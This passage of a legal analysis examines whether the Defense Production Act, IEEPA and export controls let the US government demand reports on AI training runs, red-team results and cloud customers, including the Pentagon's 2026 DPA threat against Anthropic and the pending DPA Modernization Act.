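BIS's ordinary surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending. Some include "a few non-standard questions" to suit the industry or the requesting agency. In the AI proposal, non-standard questions about security and red-team results were the main part.

The link to defense is strongest for reliability. A contractor cannot sensibly put an unpredictable model into an aircraft, just as it cannot use a bearing that fails at random. If BIS can ask a bearing maker about failure rates, it can ask an AI developer how often a model fails its tests. Mehra objects that the order targeted "abstract knowledge", whereas past Presidents used the act for production capacity and supply chains. But section 705 is a power to obtain information, so every demand under it is for knowledge of some sort. The relevant question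 is whether that knowledge concerns something the armed forces might use.

Questions about security measures fit section 705 only partly. Before relying on a model, a Defense Department buyer would want to know whether an attacker could disable or manipulate it. A thief who copies the weights, however, leaves the developer with a working model, so the American supply does not shrink. An adversary having the same model is a serious national security concern, but it fits more naturally with export controls than with a study of what American industry can provide.

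Dangerous abilities are the hardest to fit within section 705, especially the results of tests on biological weapons. BIS said that test results would reveal whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures. For example, if a developer found that its model gave real help with a pathogen, BIS could tell the health agencies, and the government could use Title III to expand vaccine production. Each step would be lawful, but BIS would be asking about a hazard to the public, and several steps separate that question from anyone's capacity to make vaccines.

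BIS also said that the results would help it ensure that developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. In its public announcement, it described limiting the risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors as imperative for the national defense. This part of its case most resembles what Mehra accuses it of. The DPA does not empower BIS to order a developer to add safeguards, so collecting information to check them does not obviously help it administer the act.

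Critical infrastructure protection gave the government a better argument, but BIS did not use it. Congress added such protection to the definition of national defense after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as part of what LawAI describes as a significant expansion of the term since the Korean War. To protect power grids and banks, American companies need to know whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. That ability also has obvious military uses. Test results on hacking therefore connect to section 705 in two fairly direct ways, while results on biological weapons connect to it in only one, much less direct way.

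Mehra disagrees with BIS less on this point than the tone of her brief suggests. She thinks courts would probably defer to a presidential order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the President framed it as a response to foreign adversaries. She would also let the President require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter attacks on defense networks. Section 705 could not support that requirement because it covers only information, so a lawyer who accepted her version would have to find the power to dictate training elsewhere in the act.

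### Hard cases

Suppose BIS sends a one-time questionnaire to everyone who owns more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, asking how many they have, where the chips are, and how soon they could make some available. This demand would be about as legally safe as any under section 705. The chips are "materials" under the act, which defines the term to include components and products, and Title I lets the President allocate materials. Mehra herself lists protecting supply chains for AI hardware as a proper use of the act. The same reasoning covers most of what the 2023 order required from owners of large computing clusters. That requirement had a stronger legal basis than the one on developers but attracted far less attention.

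Suppose BIS asks developers for red-team results every quarter. If the Defense Department were choosing models for use in weapons and wanted to compare their failure rates, BIS could define the inquiry around that purchase and would have a strong case. If BIS asked for all results on all dangerous abilities, with no purchase or program in view, it would need a court to accept every step of the argument about biological weapons. The two requests might cover almost the same information, but the strength of each would depend on its stated purpose. Mehra is right to insist that the purpose matters, even if her standard is too strict.

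A laboratory with no defense contracts would probably have to answer a section 705 request. The government can demand information from "any person", and under Title I it can require anyone capable of performing a defense contract to accept one, so a developer that refuses to sell to the military is still a possible supplier. The argument is weaker for a company that trains a very large model only to generate films. BIS could reasonably ask enough to find out what the model does, but it would struggle to explain why a study of defense capability required details of the model's safety tests.

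BIS could certainly ask a cloud provider how much computing power it has and how much it has already promised to customers, because a priority order for the Defense Department would take machines away from some of them. It would not need customers' names for that. But section 705 also covers information needed to enforce regulations issued under the act. If BIS had a valid rule requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, it could ask cloud providers which customers had rented enough machines for such a run, to find developers who had not reported. Without a valid reporting rule, BIS could not demand names on this basis. A standing duty to check every customer's identity would be much harder to defend, since most customers rent too little computing power to matter to national defense.

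### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

All of these demands leave a company free to run its business as it likes once it has answered. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA differently. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and warned that he would invoke the act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

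Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the threat two days before the deadline. He concluded that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which he called "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirements. Title I's powers vary widely in strength. The government regularly uses it to have its own orders filled first, and nobody disputed that use. The government can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the President considers necessary. The allocation power has hardly been used since the Korean War. Rozenshtein relies for that history on James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who wrote *A DPA for the 21st Century* for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

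The central question under Title I is whether the government is asking for something the company already sells. Federal emergency officials have said they can make a company accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. Baker counters that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Commerce Department's own regulations let a company refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

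If the Pentagon demanded the existing Claude model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it wanted the same product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product and that it sold Claude to no one without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would look much more like a demand for a new product. It would also raise the unsettled free-speech question of whether a developer's training choices are expression.

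He compared such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it sought. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps and grants no power over production. The DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis, but a court might still be reluctant to make a company build something it objects to.

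None of these questions arises when BIS sends a questionnaire, because a reporting duty does not displace other customers or require the company to make anything except a report. The disputes over section 705 are about whether the information is connected closely enough to the act. Under Title I, the purpose is easier to establish because the President only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and the dispute is over how much the government can make a company do. If the government won one of these arguments, it could easily lose the other.

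Rozenshtein observed that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. After the 2023 order, the company would struggle to argue that the DPA does not reach AI at all. But the DPA can cover AI without authorizing every demand on an AI company, and requiring a report on training is a much smaller demand than ordering a company to retrain a model.

The threat also affects the argument over reporting. If Title I lets the Defense Department requisition Claude as a service, then asking Anthropic what Claude can do and how much computing power it needs is plainly part of administering the act. It would be awkward for the administration that made this threat to repeat the Republican argument that Biden's reporting requirements were overreach. But the threat also gives developers a new reason to resist reporting, because officials who planned to compel supply would want precisely the kind of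 file that BIS proposed to build. Baker saw a similar worry during the pandemic, when the mere mention of the act made some people think of nationalizing industry.

### The absence of a court ruling

No court appears to have decided whether section 705 covers reports on AI training, and there was never a final rule to challenge. Mehra cites the steel seizure case to show that courts do not simply accept a President's view of his own powers, but the justices in that case had no reason to interpret section 705. She also thinks courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic or political significance.

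A case could begin when a company refuses to answer or when it sues before its answers are due. Rozenshtein expected a company that received a Title I order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask a court immediately for an emergency order. A developer has much less reason to do that over a questionnaire. BIS estimated that each company would spend only a few hundred hours a year on the quarterly reports, and the act protects companies that comply. Suing would cost more than answering, and would mean a public dispute with a department that also decides where the company's suppliers can sell their chips.

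## Congress and the renewal of the Defense Production Act

Companies had little reason to sue over a questionnaire, so critics of Biden's use of the DPA took their objections to Congress. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and members can rewrite it at each renewal.

### The objections of 2024

By the winter of 2023–24, Republican members of Congress and trade groups such as NetChoice, whose members include several of the largest technology companies, were campaigning against the order. On March 21, 2024, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee chaired by Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Three of the four witnesses opposed the order: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute. All three organizations favor light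 regulation. The fourth witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended the order.

Thierer's main complaint about the DPA was that Biden had turned a law for increasing production into one that could hold production back. This exaggerates what the reporting duty did, because a developer that filed its reports could train whatever it liked. The complaint makes more sense as a prediction that officials who see every developer's plans will eventually want the power to approve them.

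Neither Title I nor section 705 of the DPA requires an emergency, so critics who said that the DPA was for emergencies, and that AI was not one, were mistaken about the law as it stood. They had a better point if they meant that Congress should add such a requirement.

Defenders of the order could point out that it required only information, and that Presidents of both parties had used the DPA for purposes much further from war, such as clean energy under Biden. But earlier broad uses that nobody challenged in court do not show that a new one is lawful. These precedents also did not help with Republicans, many of whom thought the clean-energy uses were wrong too.

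Congress did not bar the use of the DPA for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) gives examples of bills from 2023 and 2024 that would have restricted the act. Two would have barred its use for electric vehicles and solar panels, and none of the examples concerns AI. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump gave critics what they wanted by revoking it on his first day back in office.

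Since then the argument about the DPA has been mostly about money. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the act as a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, compared with at least $13.1 billion that Congress had provided in total since fiscal 2020. The government has also started to buy shares under the act, including $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. Whether a dozen AI developers must file reports is a small matter by comparison, and the members who write the renewals have mostly left it alone.

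### The expiration dates

Section 717 of the DPA sets the expiration date for most of the act, including Section 705. Congress has extended provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Four permanent sections limit wage and price controls, protect companies from liability for complying with DPA orders, authorize voluntary agreements with industry, and provide for government review of foreign investments.

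Congress passed the last long extension of the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. That extension expired on September 30, 2025, before Congress had agreed on a replacement, and the act lapsed for about six weeks. This was at least the second lapse in 40 years, after one from October 1990 to August 1991. U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37* (2025), mainly a spending bill, ended the 2025 lapse on November 12 but extended the act only until January 30, 2026. Congress then moved the date to September 30, 2026.

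Another spending bill, H.R. 6500, set the current expiration date. It began as an extension of trade benefits for African countries, but the Senate replaced the whole text with a stopgap to fund the government. Section 2004 of the version the House took up on September 1, 2026, printed in that day's Congressional Record, changes the date in section 717(a) of the DPA from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 in August, and the House then passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

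Government funding and the DPA expire on the same day, but they are legally separate. If Congress passes another stopgap without a provision like section 2004, the government will stay open and the DPA will lapse. Lawmakers had not agreed on a stopgap by November 30, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The White House had suggested one that could run to March 31, and some Democrats wanted to use the deadline to restrict money for the Iran war. Neither side seems to be contesting the DPA, which makes another short extension likely, but the act could still lapse because of a disagreement about something else.

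### What a lapse does to a reporting duty

The 2025 lapse did not interrupt any AI reporting, because Biden's order had been revoked and BIS had never finished its rule. If the rule had been in force, the effect of the lapse would have been unclear, because Congress wrote two different end dates into the act.

Section 717 ends Title VII, apart from the permanent sections, on the expiration date. Section 705, which is in Title VII, gives the President power to demand information "while this Act is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". If section 717 controls, that power ends on the expiration date, but if section 705 controls, a lapse on December 11, 2026 would leave the President able to demand information until December 2028.

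A company resisting a demand would argue that a section cannot keep itself in force after Congress has ended it. The government would answer that this reading gives the two-year phrase no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. It could add that section 705 also contains the clause protecting companies' answers from disclosure. If the whole section expired, that protection would expire too, and Congress can hardly have meant a dispute over spending to remove confidentiality from files BIS already held.

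The government seems to have the better of this. (It might try to go further and argue that the DPA is always "in effect" because four of its sections never expire, so that the two years never begin. That would make the expiration date meaningless for section 705, and a court would probably reject it.)

The two extra years would help less with AI than they appear to, though, because the information must still be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act, and during a lapse there is much less to administer. Officials could still check whether a company had obeyed a priority order from the year before, and BIS could probably finish a survey it had already started. A new survey of training runs would be harder to justify. In 2024 BIS said it needed the reports to decide whether to stimulate the development of AI models, but in a lapse the government has no DPA subsidies to offer.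 BIS would have to rely on the sentence about industry studies and argue that the country's ability to support its defense is worth studying even when the subsidies are unavailable.

If BIS had finalized its 2024 proposal, with notifications due on July 15 and October 15, 2025, and January 15, 2026, the October deadline would have fallen in the middle of the act's lapse. A developer that decided in late July to start a 90-day run above 10^26 operations would have had nothing to report in July, and in October its lawyers could have advised that it had no duty to report. BIS could have demanded the missing notification once Congress renewed the act in November. But if the developer had resisted until the next regular deadline, BIS would first have been notified of the run in January, well after it ended.

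If the act lapses, a company that ignored the July deadline could still face prosecution, because a general federal statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law before it expired. The protection from liability is permanent, so a company would take little risk by continuing to answer an existing BIS order during a lapse. Most companies would probably keep answering, since they would expect Congress to renew the act within weeks.

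### The DPA Modernization Act

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 30, 2031. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 25, 2026 with two other Republicans and two Democrats. Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic the day before, although a bill of this length must already have been in preparation. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on April 15.

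The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), amends section 705 for all industries. Those amendments don't mention AI or training runs, and the Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill describes no limit on AI reporting. A President could still try to reinstate Biden's reporting requirements.

He would have less room, however, because of some small changes of wording that have attracted little attention:

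| | Section 705 now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the President can demand | What is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act | What is "necessary" |
| Industry studies | Information obtained "in order to perform" them | Information "essential to perform" them |
| Maximum fine for refusing to answer | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for unlawfully disclosing answers | $10,000 | $100,000 |
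| Sensitive personal information | No specific limit | The President may not use section 705 to obtain it |

At present, a company that objects to a request for information is challenging a judgment that Congress left to the President. Without the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", a court would have much more reason to decide for itself whether the government needs the information. The change from "in order to" to "essential" matters more for AI, because industry studies are the government's easiest route to reports on training. A survey of clusters would meet the new standard, since BIS could hardly study the supply of computing power without asking who has the chips. Requests for each company's tests for help with biological weapons would be harder to justify, because BIS could study how many companies are able to train very large models without seeing those tests. The open-ended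 fourth category in the 2024 proposal would be very hard to call essential.

Davidson's bill would also add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. If preparing for an epidemic is itself national defense, BIS would need a much shorter argument than it did in 2024 to connect test results on biological weapons with the DPA. The bill would therefore make it easier for BIS to show that such results concern national defense, but harder to show that it needs them.

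The higher fine of $100,000 would still be trivial for a company that can pay for a very large training run. The bill leaves the maximum prison term at one year.

The ban on collecting sensitive personal information would not affect questions about the size of a run or the security of model weights, but it might affect questions to cloud providers about their customers. The bill's definition covers personal information whose loss or disclosure could cause an individual "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness", which is broad enough to include the identity documents or payment records of a person who rents machines. BIS could still ask for the name of a corporate customer.

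H.R. 7688 would also let companies challenge an action under the DPA only in the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the case on which Mehra relies. A Texas or California developer could no longer seek a friendlier court closer to home, but it would get an appeals court ruling without first spending a year in a trial court. The bill is less clear about whether this rule covers a company that refuses to provide information and raises its objections when the government takes it to court.

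### Emergencies and emerging technology

The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting Title I, the part of the act that Hegseth probably had in mind, to national emergencies declared by the President, disasters he has declared under the main federal disaster-relief law, and public health emergencies determined by the health secretary. That would give the critics of 2024 something close to what they asked for, but only for compulsory orders, not for reports.

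The House text may not achieve even that, because it puts the new condition in section 101(b), which restricts only the use of Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Read literally, the text would require an emergency before the President could ration a scarce material among civilian buyers, but not before he could put a Pentagon order ahead of everyone else's. An order to supply Claude to the Defense Department on the government's terms looks more like a priority order than rationing. If the committee wanted to protect companies in Anthropic's position, it should have put the condition in section 101(a), which contains the basic power. Even if the condition is read to cover both uses, it offers little protection, because the President can declare a national emergency himself.

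The bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials that Congress set up in 2009 to coordinate use of the act. The subcommittee would study how new technologies affect activities essential to the national defense, and AI is one of six fields it would have to consider, along with semiconductors and biotechnology. It could not itself demand information from companies. But BIS could say that it was collecting reports on large training runs to inform a study that Congress had ordered, which is a better reason than any it had in 2024.

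The Defense Production Act Committee's record gives little reason to expect much from it. No President ever appointed the executive director that the 2009 law called for, and Congress later dropped the requirement and narrowed the committee's work mainly to reporting on Title I. H.R. 7688 would make the White House budget director the committee's executive director in an attempt to revive it. The budget director's office already has to clear every BIS survey, so the same official would coordinate use of the act and decide which questions BIS may ask.

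### The defense bill

H.R. 7688 had no companion in the Senate as of August 13, when the Congressional Research Service published its overview. Supporters could also use the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and which included the DPA renewal in 2018. In June, Davidson drafted an amendment that would add a subtitle called the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 to that bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House can vote on the amendment only if the Rules Committee allows it. Congressional leaders still had to finish the defense bill after the election, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published on October 29.

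If neither route works by early January, H.R. 7688 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House under Democratic control. The 41–0 vote suggests that the bill could keep its support there. The new majority could also amend section 705 to either include or exclude AI reports, a question the current majority left alone. Until then, each short extension leaves section 705 unchanged, including the words "in his discretion".

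## What emergency economic powers allow over domestic cloud services

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has no expiration date, so a President would still have it if section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed. IEEPA also expressly lets the President demand reports, but only on dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. That is why Biden used it in 2023 for cloud providers with foreign customers and relied on the DPA for American developers.

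### The conditions for using the act

A President who wants to use IEEPA must first declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it.

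These conditions have not restrained Presidents much. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto it.

A President may use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only to deal with the threat for which an emergency was declared, and a new threat needs a new declaration. An emergency over computer hacking would not justify requiring reports on models that might help someone design a pathogen. To require those reports, he would have to declare another emergency or rely on an existing one, such as the emergency President Clinton declared in 1994 over weapons of mass destruction.

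The act then lists nine actions the President may take, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing he may apply them to, such as the acquisition, use or exportation of property. Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 possible combinations. All of them concern property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions under the act, defines property to include contracts and services. Under that definition, a French company that rents chips in Virginia has an interest in the rental contract, the data it stores there and the weights its training run produces.

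The person or property must also be subject to U.S. jurisdiction, according to the text reproduced by the Brennan Center (2020). An American cloud provider plainly meets this condition, so the government can impose the duty on the provider even if it could never compel the foreign customer to answer.

Section 1702(a)(2) of title 50 lets the President require "any person" to keep full records of the transactions it covers and to supply complete information about them under oath, "either before, during, or after" they take place, according to the text at OpenJurist. He could therefore require notice of a training run before it begins. He can also require information about property in which a foreign national once had an interest, and any other information he needs to enforce his orders. Such reports are routine in sanctions work. For example, a bank that freezes a sanctioned person's account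 must tell the Treasury within ten business days.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President demand reports only "in exercising the authorities" it grants over property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has no such condition.

IEEPA's penalties are far heavier than the DPA's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule on cloud providers, puts the maximum civil penalty at $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A provider that failed to report a $200 million rental could owe $400 million. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

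### Informational materials, TikTok and WeChat

Congress excluded four subjects from the act:

- personal communications that transfer nothing of value;
- donations, such as food and medicine, to relieve human suffering;
- information and informational materials; and
- transactions ordinarily incident to travel.

The exception for informational materials matters most for AI. The President may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of such materials in any format. Congress added this exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It lists publications, films, artworks and news wire feeds as examples, but does not cover some exports that other laws already control.

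The best-known rulings on the exception concern software. In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps. The Commerce Department's rules for TikTok would have stopped American app stores from distributing it and, from November, stopped American companies from hosting it on their servers. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban in September and the other restrictions in December. The government argued that it was regulating dealings between businesses, not users' videos. Nichols found that it was probably still regulating informational materials indirectly, and personal communications too. In Pennsylvania, Judge Wendy Beetlestone reached a similar conclusion about informational materials in a suit by three TikTok creators.

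WeChat's users won on a different ground. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the ban because it raised serious First Amendment questions, since many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. These rulings were all preliminary, and Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021 before any appeals court had decided the question. Congress later passed a separate statute requiring TikTok to be sold or shut down, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

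A foreign developer could use the TikTok rulings to argue that a model is information, so a duty to report its training indirectly regulates an informational export. That argument is plausible against a rule that stopped foreigners from downloading published weights, but much weaker against a duty to report a training run, because the provider is renting out machines and the model does not exist yet when the customer signs the contract. The Treasury has long read the exception for informational materials to exclude those not fully created at the time of the transaction. Its reading does not bind the courts, but it fits a training run well. Commerce's TikTok rules also aimed to shut down a service that people used to speak to one another, whereas a reporting duty would leave the customer free to finish its model.

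In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the Treasury's use of IEEPA against Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where they came from. The court held that IEEPA did not cover the parts of the program that run automatically and that nobody can change or remove, because nobody could own or control them and so they were not property. A cloud provider could not use this argument, since it owns its machines and can switch them off. But the case shows that a court may hold the government to the act's exact wording even when North Korean hackers have used the software.

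### Cloud providers and foreign customers

Presidents have based their cloud orders on an emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. In early 2025, the President still described that activity to Congress as an unusual and extraordinary threat (U.S. House, *House Document 119-13*).

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump used this emergency to issue *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021). Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking American targets from them and moving on before investigators could get a legal demand to the provider. The order, which does not mention AI, directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payments and IP addresses. It also authorized the Secretary to restrict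 the accounts of particular foreigners, or of customers in particular countries, if hackers there were abusing American services.

Biden added AI in section 4.2(c) of his October 2023 order. He told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person did business with them to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to get equivalent reports from foreign companies that resell their services.

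Biden set an interim test to apply until the Secretary set a permanent one. It used the DPA thresholds for runs and clusters, but required a report only if the training met both. If a foreign company had rented the 40,000 chips in the earlier worked example, its run would have passed the first threshold but its cluster would have fallen short of the second, so the provider would not have had to report the run.

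BIS published the proposed rule for both orders in January 2024. It argued that large models can assist or automate hacking, so knowing who is training them helps the government deal with the 2015 emergency. BIS stretched this argument in places. Its list of dangerous abilities included generating disinformation, but Trump's order had defined malicious cyber activity as an attempt to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. A model that writes false news stories may do harm without compromising any computer. A court could remove that item and leave the others, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

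Providers would have had to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model. BIS left the technical threshold to later notices. The report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. If a foreign company signed a contract on March 1 for a run starting on May 1, the provider would have had to report by March 16, about six weeks before the run. Under the quarterly timetable that BIS later proposed for developers, the first notification would have been due on April 15.

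Cloud providers often do not know what their customers are training, and a reporting duty that depended on actual knowledge would give them a reason not to ask. BIS therefore counted a provider as having knowledge if it had reason to believe that a covered run was likely, or if it deliberately avoided finding out. Providers would have had to report the customer's identity and source of payment, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures for protecting the weights.

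BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, and does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not affect his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, so BIS could still finalize the identity-check requirements. BIS might also claim that the 2021 order alone supports training reports, since it lets the Secretary use all of IEEPA's powers to carry out its purposes. That would be a strained reading of an order about who holds an account, and a President who wanted the reports could easily sign a new order.

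### The tariff ruling and the reporting power

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and taxed imports from nearly every country, relying on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts had ruled against him but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled.

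Roberts wrote for the Court in Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the rest of his opinion, including the discussion of the major questions doctrine. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. "Regulate" ordinarily means to control by rule, and the government could not name any statute in which the word included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. None of the nine verbs involves raising revenue.

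This reasoning barely affects the reporting power. A report raises no revenue, and the act expressly authorizes the President to require "reports" but never uses the word "tariff". The identity checks in the 2021 order are slightly more open to challenge because they depend on the act's verbs, but they still fit the majority's definition of regulating. Kagan, writing for three justices, gave quotas and quarantines as examples of what the President may impose on imports. Requiring a provider to identify a foreign customer before renting to it is a similar condition. The majority declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

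A challenger could still use one of the majority's arguments. The majority treated the fact that no earlier President had found a tariff power in IEEPA as strong evidence that none existed, and no President before Biden had used the act to collect reports on AI training. But Presidents had used it for decades to collect reports on other foreign dealings, so only the subject was new.

### Four customers of one provider

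Suppose an American company rents 100,000 chips in a Virginia data center to a customer for 90 days, and the customer uses them for a training run of about 3 × 10^26 operations. Whether IEEPA allows the government to demand a report depends on who the customer is.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act clearly applies when a French drug-design company rents computing power from an American cloud provider, because the company has an interest in the contract and the provider is an American business dealing with a foreigner. The company might object that its work has nothing to do with hacking. The government would answer that it cannot tell which foreign customers are harmless until it knows who they are and what they are training, and a court would probably accept this. A more practical way out would have been to rent machines in Ireland from the provider's Irish subsidiary, because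 BIS did not count foreign subsidiaries as American providers.

The French company's Delaware subsidiary is a "United States person" under Executive Order 13984, as is any entity organized under American law, whoever owns it. BIS's reporting trigger would therefore have applied only if the subsidiary was acting for its parent. The provider would have had to report if the parent were going to own the weights, but it could have argued that no foreign person was involved if the subsidiary meant to keep the model and sell it to American customers.

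The act gives the President more authority than the order uses. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity, holding that a foreigner's beneficial interest is enough even when an American corporation has legal title. The Treasury also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it. A President could probably extend the reporting duty to majority foreign-owned subsidiaries by changing the definition in the order.

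A foreigner who owns 10% of an American startup has an interest in its shares, but the cloud contract belongs to the startup. BIS proposed requiring cloud providers to identify anyone who had substantial control of a customer or owned at least 25% of it. If a foreign national owns half of a fund that owns 40% of the startup, multiplying the two stakes gives 20%, which is below the 25% threshold. Providers would have had to identify an owner above the threshold, but the training run would have been reportable only if the startup was training the model for a foreign person.

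It is uncertain how far the act itself extends here. A foreign investor with 60% makes the startup resemble the Delaware subsidiary. A foreign bank that lends to the startup and takes the weights as security has a direct interest in the weights, however few shares it holds. The government could also argue that "any interest" covers even a small passive shareholding. That reading would be very broad, because foreign investment is common in American AI. SoftBank of Japan, for example, is a major investor in OpenAI. If any foreign shareholder were enough, almost every publicly traded company in the country would meet the foreign-interest condition. A court would probably want a closer connection between the foreigner and the property in the transaction.

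When an American laboratory with American owners rents computers to train a model for itself, no foreigner has an interest in the contract, the data or the weights. The President therefore cannot use emergency economic powers to regulate the rental or require reports on it.

The threat of foreign spies stealing model weights would justify declaring an emergency under IEEPA, but the act also requires a foreign property interest, which would-be thieves do not have. The chips may have come from Taiwan, but their maker has no interest in them after selling them. Foreigners may later pay to use the finished model, and the government could ask about those sales, but that would not let it demand information about the training run. The majority in *Learning Resources* described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description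 does not cover an American laboratory renting from an American provider.

The government could justify at most an identity check for American customers, since a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them who they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that providers collect names, addresses and payment details from all customers but verify the identities of only the foreign ones. This check would not give a provider grounds to ask an American laboratory how many operations its training run would take.

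The result would change if the data center had foreign owners. If a foreign investment fund owned the building and the chips, it would have an interest in the property the laboratory was renting, and the President could demand a report on the rental. A laboratory could avoid this by renting elsewhere or buying its own machines. Several of the largest American developers own at least part of the computing power they use, so reports under IEEPA would not cover many of the largest runs in the country.

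## Export controls on model weights and on the services of US persons

Export controls under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) do not require a foreign property interest, so they reach some companies that IEEPA does not. An American laboratory that owns its machines and model outright can still need permission before it shares the model with a foreigner. But the act covers what a company sends or shows to foreigners, and a company can train a very large model without doing either.

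### What the act controls

Most of the act's controls apply to items that leave the country. BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology and decides which of them need a licence for which destinations. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. The controls still apply after export, so a French buyer may need American permission to resell a chip to a Chinese company.

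An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. Under BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa does.

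The act also covers "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons", in the words of *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. These controls can apply even when no American product is involved.

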